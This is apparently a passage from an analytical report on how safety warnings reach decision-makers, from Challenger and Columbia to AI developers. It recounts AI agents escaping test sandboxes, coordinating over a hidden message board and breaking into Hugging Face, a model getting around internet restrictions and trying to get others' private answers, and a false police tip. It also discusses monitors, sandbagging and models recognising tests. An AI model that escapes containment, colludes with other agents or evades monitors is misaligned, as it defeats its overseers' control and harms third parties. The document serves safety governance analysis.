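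With b = 1/4, even two categories give exactly 1, so the lower one would have no width. That leaves only one possible message, from which the executive learns nothing. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses the same limit to check whether language models reveal more than a self-interested adviser would.

Even three possible messages reduce the executive's expected squared error by about 81% compared with hearing nothing. A cautious adviser's "low" is informative because someone who always wants more protection has no reason to understate the need. The same adviser's "high" is less precise, covering more than half the range. A product manager who wants less protection than the executive does gives precise alarms and vague reassurances. The executive should therefore probably take it very seriously when the product manager says that a model needs work.

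The strict limit applies when one adviser sends one message about one question. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, show that a longer conversation can work better than a single message for values of b between 1/8 and about 0.35, including some where a single message is useless. People talking across a network can also do at least as well as the original pair, according to *Who Says What* (2026). With two advisers, the executive can compare their accounts. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, describes a case in which both advisers tell the truth because any disagreement leads to an outcome they both dislike, but warns that this may not be realistic. The problem is very different when the executive can verify the evidence, because the adviser can no longer say just anything.

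People are also more honest than the model predicts. In laboratory experiments, Cai and Wang (2006) found that advisers revealed more than self-interest alone would justify, and that listeners trusted the advisers more than they should have.

The number b measures only the gap between what the adviser and the executive want, so it leaves out the interests of outsiders affected by the decision. A safety lead and a chief executive who both own shares in the company and want to launch may communicate perfectly and still accept a risk that the public would reject.

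### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the launch of Challenger planned for the next morning. Forecasters expected a night well below freezing. On a conference call with NASA, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson argued that the rubber O-rings that kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints would harden in the cold and seal too slowly. On the coldest launch so far, when the O-rings were at 53°F, soot had blown past the first of the two seals. Thiokol recommended that NASA not launch until the O-rings were at least that warm.

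Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, challenged the evidence because gas had also escaped on a launch at 75°F and the engineers could not quantify the effect of temperature. One manager said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Another, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call to recommend a launch.

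In a normal review, a contractor had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. Boisjoly told the presidential commission on the accident that this time it was "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. This change matters most when evidence is thin. On the call, weak data on cold O-rings became a reason to launch, although under the normal rule they would have been a reason to wait.

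The evidence linking cold to O-ring damage was stronger than it looked to those on the call, because they had compared temperatures only for flights with damage. When the commission later included the undamaged flights, it counted three cases of damage in 20 flights at 66°F or above, and damage on all four flights at 63°F or below. By plotting only the failures, staff had unintentionally left out the comparison that would have made their case.

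Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, did not tell the officials who gave the final approval that there had been a dispute. According to the commission, those officials did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. The recommendation on record, signed by Thiokol, was to launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

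The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the accident and rejected the idea that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) offers two other explanations. One is structural secrecy, in which an organisation's divisions, reporting rules and specialisms keep people from understanding a problem, even if nobody intends to conceal it. Mulloy and Reinartz considered the issue settled at their level, and they understood the reporting rules to mean that a settled issue did not need to go higher.

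The other explanation, the normalisation of deviance, covers the preceding years. The design did not allow for hot gas eroding the O-rings, but engineers found erosion after a flight in 1981. They studied it, concluded that the seals had enough margin and accepted the risk. When later flights returned with erosion, staff increasingly compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Thiokol's staff had approved these judgements, so on the eve of the launch its engineers were arguing against their own company's record.

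Boisjoly and others put more weight on pressure from NASA than Vaughan does. The disagreement matters because an organisation can replace a few managers who suppressed a warning, but if those managers were following its ordinary rules, their successors will probably do the same. Vaughan's reading of the records is persuasive about how the managers saw their own conduct. But it covers one case that ended in disaster, so we can't tell from it how often the same habits led engineers to accept an oddity that was harmless.

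### Columbia and the missing pictures

Seventeen years later, NASA again asked worried engineers to prove their case. In January 2003, during the launch of the shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off and struck the left wing. Engineers assessing the damage wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing in orbit. The accident investigation board identified three separate requests for images, none of which succeeded.

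Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked colleagues whether anyone had a firm requirement for the pictures, but she did not speak to the engineers who wanted them. Nobody she asked said yes, and managers cancelled a request that had already reached the Defense Department. The engineers needed the pictures to show that the damage was serious, but managers wanted proof of that before requesting any.

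Doubts also dropped out of the engineers' analysis as it moved up. According to the title of one slide, test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the method probably overstated the damage. Smaller type near the bottom gave the foam's estimated size as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. Managers heard that the strike did not endanger the flight. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and seven more astronauts died.

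One engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email calling the decision not to seek images wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He did not send it.

### Why people say nothing

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that staff throughout an organisation can fall silent because they come to share a belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. Managers are often the cause. Those who dislike criticism, or who assume that they know best and that disagreement is unhealthy, tend to centralise decisions and give staff few ways to report bad news. Staff notice this and tell each other. Managers then hear few objections and take this as agreement.

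The 2000 article presents a theory and reports no new data. Reitzig and Maciejovsky describe a later survey of 40 employees, who gave hierarchy as a reason for silence in 20% of the cases mentioned. Reitzig and Maciejovsky also ran laboratory experiments to separate the effect of futility from that of fear. Participants became much less willing to pass ideas up when they believed their efforts gave them little control over the outcome. Fear of criticism for a mistake seemed to play a minor part, but participants were not risking their careers, so fear may matter more at work.

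If staff stay silent more because they think speaking up is futile than because they fear punishment, promising not to punish critics won't be enough. Executives would also need to show what they did with earlier warnings, including those they rejected. Some silence has a more ordinary cause, which is that capable people often think their job is to solve problems and would rather fix a fault than trouble the boss with it.

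### How well the comparison fits AI developers

Normalisation of deviance is hard to identify at AI companies because they rarely have a standard as definite as an O-ring specification. Engineers at Thiokol could point to a design that did not allow for erosion, but for many of the behaviours that AI evaluators test, such as manipulation, nobody has established how much is too much. When a company revises a threshold after a model reaches it, staff may be lowering their standards or correcting a bad first guess, and the revised document may look the same to an outsider either way. OpenAI underestimated what its model could do before the Hugging Face breach, but that alone does not show that staff had grown used to warning signs.

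AI developers also tend to have flatter hierarchies than NASA and its contractors had. An evaluator's finding may reach the chief executive after two or three handovers. If each handover preserves 80% of the information, 64% remains after two and 51% after three. Having fewer handovers reduces the problem Tullock described, but not the one March and Simon described, because a single summary can remove the doubts from a result.

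Staff at these companies talk across teams, often in shared Slack channels, where a researcher can read about another team's test and question it the same day. This open discussion provides many of the bypass routes that Downs wanted. Thiokol's engineers in Utah, by contrast, depended on a telephone call that their own managers controlled. Open discussion works less well when a company restricts a project to a small group for security, as it may with its most dangerous models. It can also leave everyone assuming that someone else has taken up the matter.

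AI evaluators can also collect more evidence than NASA, which had a couple of dozen flights to learn from and one evening to debate them. Evaluators can repeat a doubtful test thousands of times if they are given enough time and computing power before the launch date.

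## Warnings during training and staff use

Long before a release review, staff decide which training runs to monitor, whether an alert is serious enough to stop a test, and when their colleagues can begin using the model. Some dangerous models never reach a release review. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of this, so a review held only before release would not have covered that model.

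### Who knew what before the Hugging Face attack

The attack began during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) should have had no access to the internet or to each other.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during training, before the breach, one agent left a message for others on 12 May, and agents first gained unauthorised internet access on 26 May. At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using what had become a shared message board and also saw forbidden internet access. One team knew, so The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* is imprecise in describing this as something OpenAI knew in late May. OpenAI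 has not named the team or explained what it did next, so we can't tell whether it kept the observation to itself or told people who did nothing.

The team had a formal way to raise the matter. On 28 May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which included a plan for responding to safety incidents. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, an employee's report, an automated alert or a user's complaint can start an investigation under that plan. But the framework left much for staff to decide. OpenAI wrote that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which permits a review during training but doesn't require one.

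On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious scanning of OpenAI's research network. The staff who responded traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using an improvised message board. On-call staff then advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

This decision most needs explaining because the responders had already found the message board. They seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service the day before, which was worse. OpenAI has not published the reasons for the advice. It is also unclear who received it, or whether the on-call staff had heard about the observations in May.

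The agents kept their access for another week. Late on 4 July, their activity overloaded the service and caused an outage. This time responders found the administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at this point that the message board existed, or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet responders had traced the 27 June alert to the board a week before the outage. Somewhere between the on-call staff and these leaders, the information got lost or stopped seeming important. This looks like the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA, although OpenAI has published too little about its reporting lines to confirm it. The repair cleared the messages from the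 service as a side effect, so the leaders had less reason to ask about them.

By 8 July the agents had found another way to get online and set up a new message board. Most of the attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July but did not know who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

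OpenAI received a new alert on 19 July and at first saw no link to Hugging Face. The next day its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted the company to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation and found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) calls this exchange the moment OpenAI found out it was responsible. Each company held part of the evidence, so OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection if Hugging Face had not shared its findings.

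By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving that family of research models. They later found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Missing knowledge, bad judgement or pressure

A company can miss a danger even when each of its employees reasons well, if the warnings are spread among them. Suppose staff think there is a 1% chance that agents have seriously escaped their controls, and that each of three warnings is five times as likely if they have. Someone who sees one warning should raise the estimate to about 5%, while someone who sees all three should raise it to about 56%, provided that the warnings are independent. If the company stops a test whenever the estimated risk exceeds 30%, three people who have each seen only one warning will let the test continue, even though anyone who had seen all three would stop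 it.

Staff may also misjudge the evidence. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so they may expect it to set off security alarms even when nothing is wrong. If they think a warning is equally likely whether or not something is wrong, their estimate of the chance that something is wrong stays at 1%, however many warnings they share.

The leaders in July clearly did not know that agents were working together. They might have paused testing for longer if they had, because blocking one route does little to stop a group that shares what it learns. But they did know that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and testing resumed two days later, so somebody must have judged the repairs sufficient.

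The decision on 27 June looks more like a misjudgment of importance. The responders knew about the message board but thought the test could continue. That decision may have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts its staff investigated that spring and found harmless, and an on-call team that stopped a test for every odd result would soon be stopping most tests.

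There is no direct evidence of pressure to continue. A launch deadline can't explain the decisions, since OpenAI did not intend to launch the main model. Staff could still have felt pressure to finish the tests, because the results help OpenAI choose safeguards for the models it does release. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the technical report for including essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The criticism is fair, because outsiders can't tell whether employees were under pressure without knowing their reasoning.

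The independent investigation did not fill this gap. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conducted it for METR, with Greenblatt contributing from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* covers what the agents did. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the team's observations in late May, and also excluded OpenAI's own investigation process. Almost all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later, after the tests had resumed.

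In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that a company with a large financial interest chose its investigators and decided what they could see. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They described OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and said the report notes any removal by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions. The investigators' findings about the agents may therefore be sound, but they tell us little about the staff.

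In July, a spokesperson said that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing OpenAI's own review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI was still reviewing how it handles such incidents when it published its technical report on 26 August, but it admitted that weaknesses in how staff responded to early warnings and passed them on had contributed to the attack.

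OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most coding work by staff, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

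The other choice was to keep tasks that nobody had solved. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack were among those 198. Agents stuck on a hopeless task had the strongest reason to look for another way to pass. But some of the 198 may have been merely very difficult, and removing them all would have taken away tasks that evaluators use to find out when a new model is more dangerous than the last one.

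### A model that OpenAI took back from its staff

OpenAI handled another set of warnings better. In July 2026, it described warnings from the model for very long tasks that it had given to some staff and then withdrawn. The model kept trying when earlier models would have given up. In one case, it was told to post its results only on Slack, but it followed a public project's instructions to post them on GitHub instead. To do this, it spent about an hour getting around the restrictions that kept it off the internet. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other people had already copied the idea.

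In another case, the model tried to recover other participants' private answers to a problem. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so tests and controls that examined single actions had missed such behaviour. OpenAI paused access after several incidents of this kind. Staff turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

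They then replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and staff judged everything that got through to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. In another, the model explored machines that its user was running and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees. An outsider might have rated these cases as more severe, and the decision to restore access depended partly on the staff's rating.

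This case was easier than the Hugging Face one because few people had access, OpenAI was monitoring them, and those using the model could see when it disobeyed. A warning could therefore more directly reach someone able to act. But OpenAI has not said who ordered the pause or how many incidents led to it, so we can't compare how quickly staff acted.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and said that it had restored access several weeks earlier. So by around the end of June, some of its staff had learned that a persistent model may work around a sandbox, and had built a monitor in response. But the hacking tests ran without the company's monitors into July. Either the people running those tests did not know what their colleagues had learned, or they thought it did not apply to their tests.

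### Anthropic and the false police tip

Staff also make safety decisions when they write the instructions for a routine test. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported several unintended actions by its Claude models during tests and internal use. The best known involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released a year earlier. The model was assigned to visit randomly chosen web pages, invent example tasks for them and carry those tasks out.

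On 18 July a Claude model reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

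That list covered the obvious dangers but missed a form that the public uses to contact detectives. The harm was small because the website marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police were angrier about the delay, which they called unacceptable and put at two months. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent it, which is closer to three months than to the police's estimate of two.

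Detecting a false tip and reporting it are separate jobs, although the police complained about both together. A company that is slow to detect false tips needs better monitoring or more people reading transcripts. If staff find one and then take weeks to tell the victim, more monitoring would not help, because the delay is more likely to come from legal review, uncertainty about who is responsible, or a wish to investigate everything before admitting to anything.

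Anthropic said that in most of the reported cases, when Claude could not complete a task, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company briefed the White House on the cases involving government bodies and notified each agency. It also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a broad response to an incident with little direct harm, and it makes models harder to test on the work customers will give them, since they can't reach real websites.

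Anthropic has also automated part of the decision to stop a task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, who decides whether to restart the task. This is a safer default than leaving the task running while someone decides whether to interrupt it. The classifier might not have caught the police tip, though, because the model was allowed to use the internet and broke no explicit rule by filling in a form.

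### The September pause

OpenAI's new procedures faced their first serious test within a month. On 20 September 2026, a model in training reached the public internet when it was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. This incident was separate from the events that led to the two-week pause in August.

Monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for about two and a half more hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). If the alert was severe enough to fall under OpenAI's 30-minute rule and reached someone promptly, the response took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

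The response was still far quicker than the one in the early summer, when agents had unauthorised internet access for weeks. It was also broader, because after stopping the affected run, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

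The second assumption held, but the first did not. Writing them down beforehand helped, because once the model got online nobody could argue that the original case for continuing still stood. In June, by contrast, on-call staff had to decide for themselves whether a message board undermined the case for running ExploitGym, possibly without a written case to check it against. But the September safety case did not prevent the escape. OpenAI's explanation covers detection but not the automatic shutdown, which failed after the alarm went off.

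Before restarting, OpenAI required staff to confirm that they had closed the gap and to carry out further red-teaming. The pause ended on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. In July, the hacking tests had resumed two days after responders found the break-in. OpenAI has since moved frontier training offline and used its strongest models to attack the new containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found further weaknesses, including new routes to the internet. Passing one round of red-teaming is therefore limited evidence that a sandbox will hold.

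### Safety cases and reviews before staff use

OpenAI's September guidelines for the safety documentation it wants during training cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of model misbehaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

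Requiring such documents gives more influence to the staff who write them, because they choose which assumptions to state and what evidence is enough to support those assumptions. An author who wants the run to continue may write a persuasive case and unintentionally leave out an awkward possibility. Having someone else challenge the argument would help, as would listing in advance the observations that would invalidate it, such as a message between agents that should be isolated from each other.

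In August OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The record of June and July is least clear on these points. The company also began to require monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident. This closes the gap that left ExploitGym unmonitored.

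日本時事新聞 reported that by November, OpenAI had a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and another that halts work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Being able to carry out an order faster would have made no difference on 27 June, when staff considered stopping the test and advised against it. The automatic halt might have helped, because it does not depend on anyone deciding that the alert is important.

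OpenAI requires reviews before staff use a model and before its release, but its public descriptions do not make clear who conducts them or whether the reviewers can block a model. The Safety Advisory Group probably has a role in reviewing the most capable models, since the Preparedness Framework covers some systems that only staff will use. For other models, the reviewers could be an independent safety team or the researchers who built the model and want their colleagues to try it, and these two groups would have very different reasons to block it.

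The review before staff use would have suited the long-running model, whose failures appeared once employees gave it real work. It would have done less in the Hugging Face case, because those agents were still in the research stage, where OpenAI was testing how dangerous they were. No model was about to move to the next stage when the on-call staff gave their advice.

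## Who chooses the tests, sets the time for them and judges the results

When a model comes up for release, the evidence about it depends on which harms evaluators choose to look for, which version of the model they test, how hard they push it and how often they repeat each test. Somebody then has to decide what result is bad enough to matter. Other staff limit all these choices, mostly by setting the launch date and competing for the same computing power.

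### Which harms to test

OpenAI's evaluators take their list of catastrophic harms from the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI tests every release the framework covers for three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. To join the list, a danger must have a plausible route to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must be new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. Staff must also be able to measure the ability that could cause it.

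Evaluators have some control over later releases because dangers need to be measured. OpenAI keeps a second list of dangers that it researches but does not routinely measure. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. An evaluator who builds a good test for such a danger removes one reason for leaving it off the main list.

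People outside the evaluation team shape the lists too. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the second list, partly because nobody can fully study them without classified information. It dropped persuasion from the framework because the harm did not fit its definition of severe, and chose to handle it through usage rules and misuse investigations. Lesser harms get tested for only if someone thinks of them. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, when it shipped an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

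### Which version to test, and how hard to push it

Evaluators need a model that doesn't change during testing, but researchers often keep training it until shortly before launch. An early checkpoint leaves more time for tests but is less like the model customers will get. When staff expect a model to be dangerous before release, OpenAI's framework calls for testing an "appropriate checkpoint" and leaves them to decide which one that is. A sensible compromise is to run every test on an early version and repeat the most worrying ones on the final version, which only works if researchers stop changing the model early enough to leave time for the repeats.

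Evaluators then have to draw out what the model can do, a step they call elicitation. OpenAI's tests are meant to approximate what a determined attacker could get from the model. Staff are supposed to use the model's strongest settings, a variant that almost never refuses a request, and the best available scaffold (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). If the company plans to publish the weights, they are also supposed to try retraining the model for the harmful task being tested. Evaluators need help with all of this from the people who train models and allocate computing power.

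The choice of method can greatly change a result. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt per task will report that the model is weak at hacking. But an attacker who can see which attempts worked and try again has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts with the same model.

OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability, because users may find better methods after release. A model may also sandbag, doing worse on a test than it would in real use. Under the framework, evaluators who can't overcome this should assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

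### How many trials

For rare failures, the number of trials can matter as much as their design. If a model fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n trials is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model fails once in every 10,000 trials on average, evaluators who run 1,000 trials have only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. With 30,000 trials, the chance rises to about 95%. Yet at that failure rate, a product that handles ten million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 failures daily.

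An evaluator who sees no failures in n independent trials can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 1 in 300, about 30 times the rate in the example.

How long this takes depends on the task. A team that can run 50 trials at once will finish 30,000 one-minute conversations in ten hours. If each trial is an eight-hour coding task, the same team completes 150 a day and would need 200 days to reach 30,000. After a week it has run 1,050 and has only about a 10% chance of having seen the failure. Shortening the schedule from a month to a week therefore has little effect on tests of short tasks but greatly weakens tests of long ones, which matter more as models work for longer without supervision.

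Real trials are also less independent than the formula assumes. Evaluators usually write a limited number of prompts and run each many times. Suppose the model can fail in only one situation in 1,000, and fails there a tenth of the time. Its overall failure rate is still 1 in 10,000. If evaluators run 30,000 different situations once each, they have the same 95% chance of seeing a failure. If they run 300 situations 100 times each, the chance is about 26%, because they will probably not include any situation in which the model can fail. A system card may list 30,000 trials in both cases.

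Trials can share other weaknesses. If the grading software doesn't recognise a certain failure, it will miss that failure in every trial. And if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason, more trials of the same kind won't reveal how it behaves with customers.

### A week for GPT-4o, days for its successors

Two newspaper investigations suggest how much launch dates have constrained testing at OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its preparedness tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date set by its leaders. Employees said the company had invited them to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. One said they had "basically failed at the process".

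OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that this was not the best way to do it and the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI also described months of outside red-teaming for the same model, which is compatible with this account because the complaint was about the tests for catastrophic risk.

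The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate OpenAI's newest models, down from several months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. The newspaper also reported complaints that testers sometimes worked on earlier checkpoints and that OpenAI had done only limited retraining of models to probe for misuse.

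OpenAI said that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It also said that the checkpoints were basically identical to the models it released, and that there was no agreed method for retraining a model to test it. The Preparedness Framework it published a few days later similarly argues that more frequent releases require tests that can run quickly and at scale. This is a reasonable answer for short automated tests, but it is less reassuring about dangers that people notice by working with a model for weeks.

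Both articles relied largely on anonymous sources, who may have been unusually unhappy. The articles are also dated, and evidence about 2026 is patchy. Outside evaluators at METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before its release. OpenAI released Astra 28 days after concluding that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. It has not said how long its own evaluators had for each test, and its framework sets no minimum time.

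Anthropic has since introduced a fixed delay for a different purpose. Under a rule introduced at the end of November 2026, a new frontier model can't help improve the next one for 14 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A rule like this gives evaluators time that a product manager can't take away by moving a launch date, and evaluators rarely have that. But it restricts only one internal use of the model, and Anthropic could still release a model to customers on a tighter schedule.

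### Replaying old conversations

Staff can save time by not writing every test by hand. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes how staff take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, while an automated audit looks for new kinds. Staff use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the behaviour will occur after release. Once the model is out, they check the forecast by applying the same graders to real conversations.

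In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues simulated deployment to forecast rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in four GPT-5 series releases. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had adjusted the method after the model came out.

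In the headline result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%). These cases include only behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and for which the company also had an older kind of test to compare. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to nearly 100%. When the researchers included behaviours that the older tests did not cover, the figure was 84%.

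The older tests got 7 of the 13 right, which is about what chance would give. OpenAI was using these tests, made up of prompts that had caused previous models to misbehave, for system cards and launch decisions. Evaluators choose such prompts to stress a model, and a test can do that well without predicting how often ordinary users will see a problem. But an executive who took a better score as a sign that the new model would behave better was relying on weak evidence.

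The simulation did less well when compared with the simple assumption that each behaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were closer for 11 of 20 behaviours but no better on average. Of the 11 behaviours whose frequency changed a lot, its forecasts were closer for 8. These behaviours matter most for a launch, but nobody knows which ones they are until afterwards. An evaluator who gets an alarming forecast before release therefore has to ask whether the model has changed or the simulation is wrong.

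The worst error shows why that question is difficult. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors, and Williams and colleagues think engineers can fix much of this. The method would still have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. It seems better at detecting a behaviour than at predicting how common it will be, although one discovery is weak evidence for this.

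A clearer success is that models do not seem to identify the simulation as a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it labelled about 5% of both the real and the simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of those from conventional tests.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it could miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Old conversations may also fail to test a new model's new abilities. The main study left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's models through other software, and anyone who attached a file, and it replayed only one reply at a time.

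Long tasks with tools are harder to replay, because the model may try to edit files or websites that have changed since the original conversation. In a separate trial with 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, the researchers had another model imitate the tools. At first, a model acting as judge mistook the imitation for the real session in only 11.6% of comparisons. Once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and records of past tool use, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

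The method leaves staff a good deal of influence, because they still decide which behaviours to track and how to instruct the grader. But it also produces forecasts that can be checked. If OpenAI published them before each release and the actual rates afterwards, outsiders could learn how far to trust its evaluators.

### Showing an ability and ruling it out

Evaluators need much more evidence to rule out a dangerous ability than to show that a model has it. One convincing demonstration may be enough to show that the ability exists, but to rule it out, evaluators have to show that serious attempts failed and give a reason to think that better attempts would fail too.

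In the earlier example, the model succeeded in six of 40 hacking attempts, which were too few to tell whether its true success rate was above the 20% threshold. If it kept succeeding 15% of the time, evaluators would need about 250 attempts to bring the top of the plausible range below 20%. Even then, the result would apply only to the scaffold and settings they used.

A company needs to decide what to do when tests have neither shown that a model is dangerous nor ruled it out. If it adds safeguards only when evaluators have shown a danger, weak testing makes a launch easier. Adding them unless evaluators have ruled the danger out gives product managers a reason to want better tests, because weak testing then makes a launch harder. This second rule reverses the burden of proof that NASA's managers put on the Challenger engineers, who were expected to show that the launch was unsafe. Its drawback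 is that customers will sometimes face restrictions on a harmless model.

The wording of the threshold also leaves room for judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a change to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people who want to build them and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, since a good textbook also helps. But whoever changed the wording affected the classification more than another month of testing could have.

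### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold for High hacking ability but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High as a precaution. For a model at that level, OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards against misalignment (the risk that the model itself pursues harmful aims) before large-scale use inside the company.

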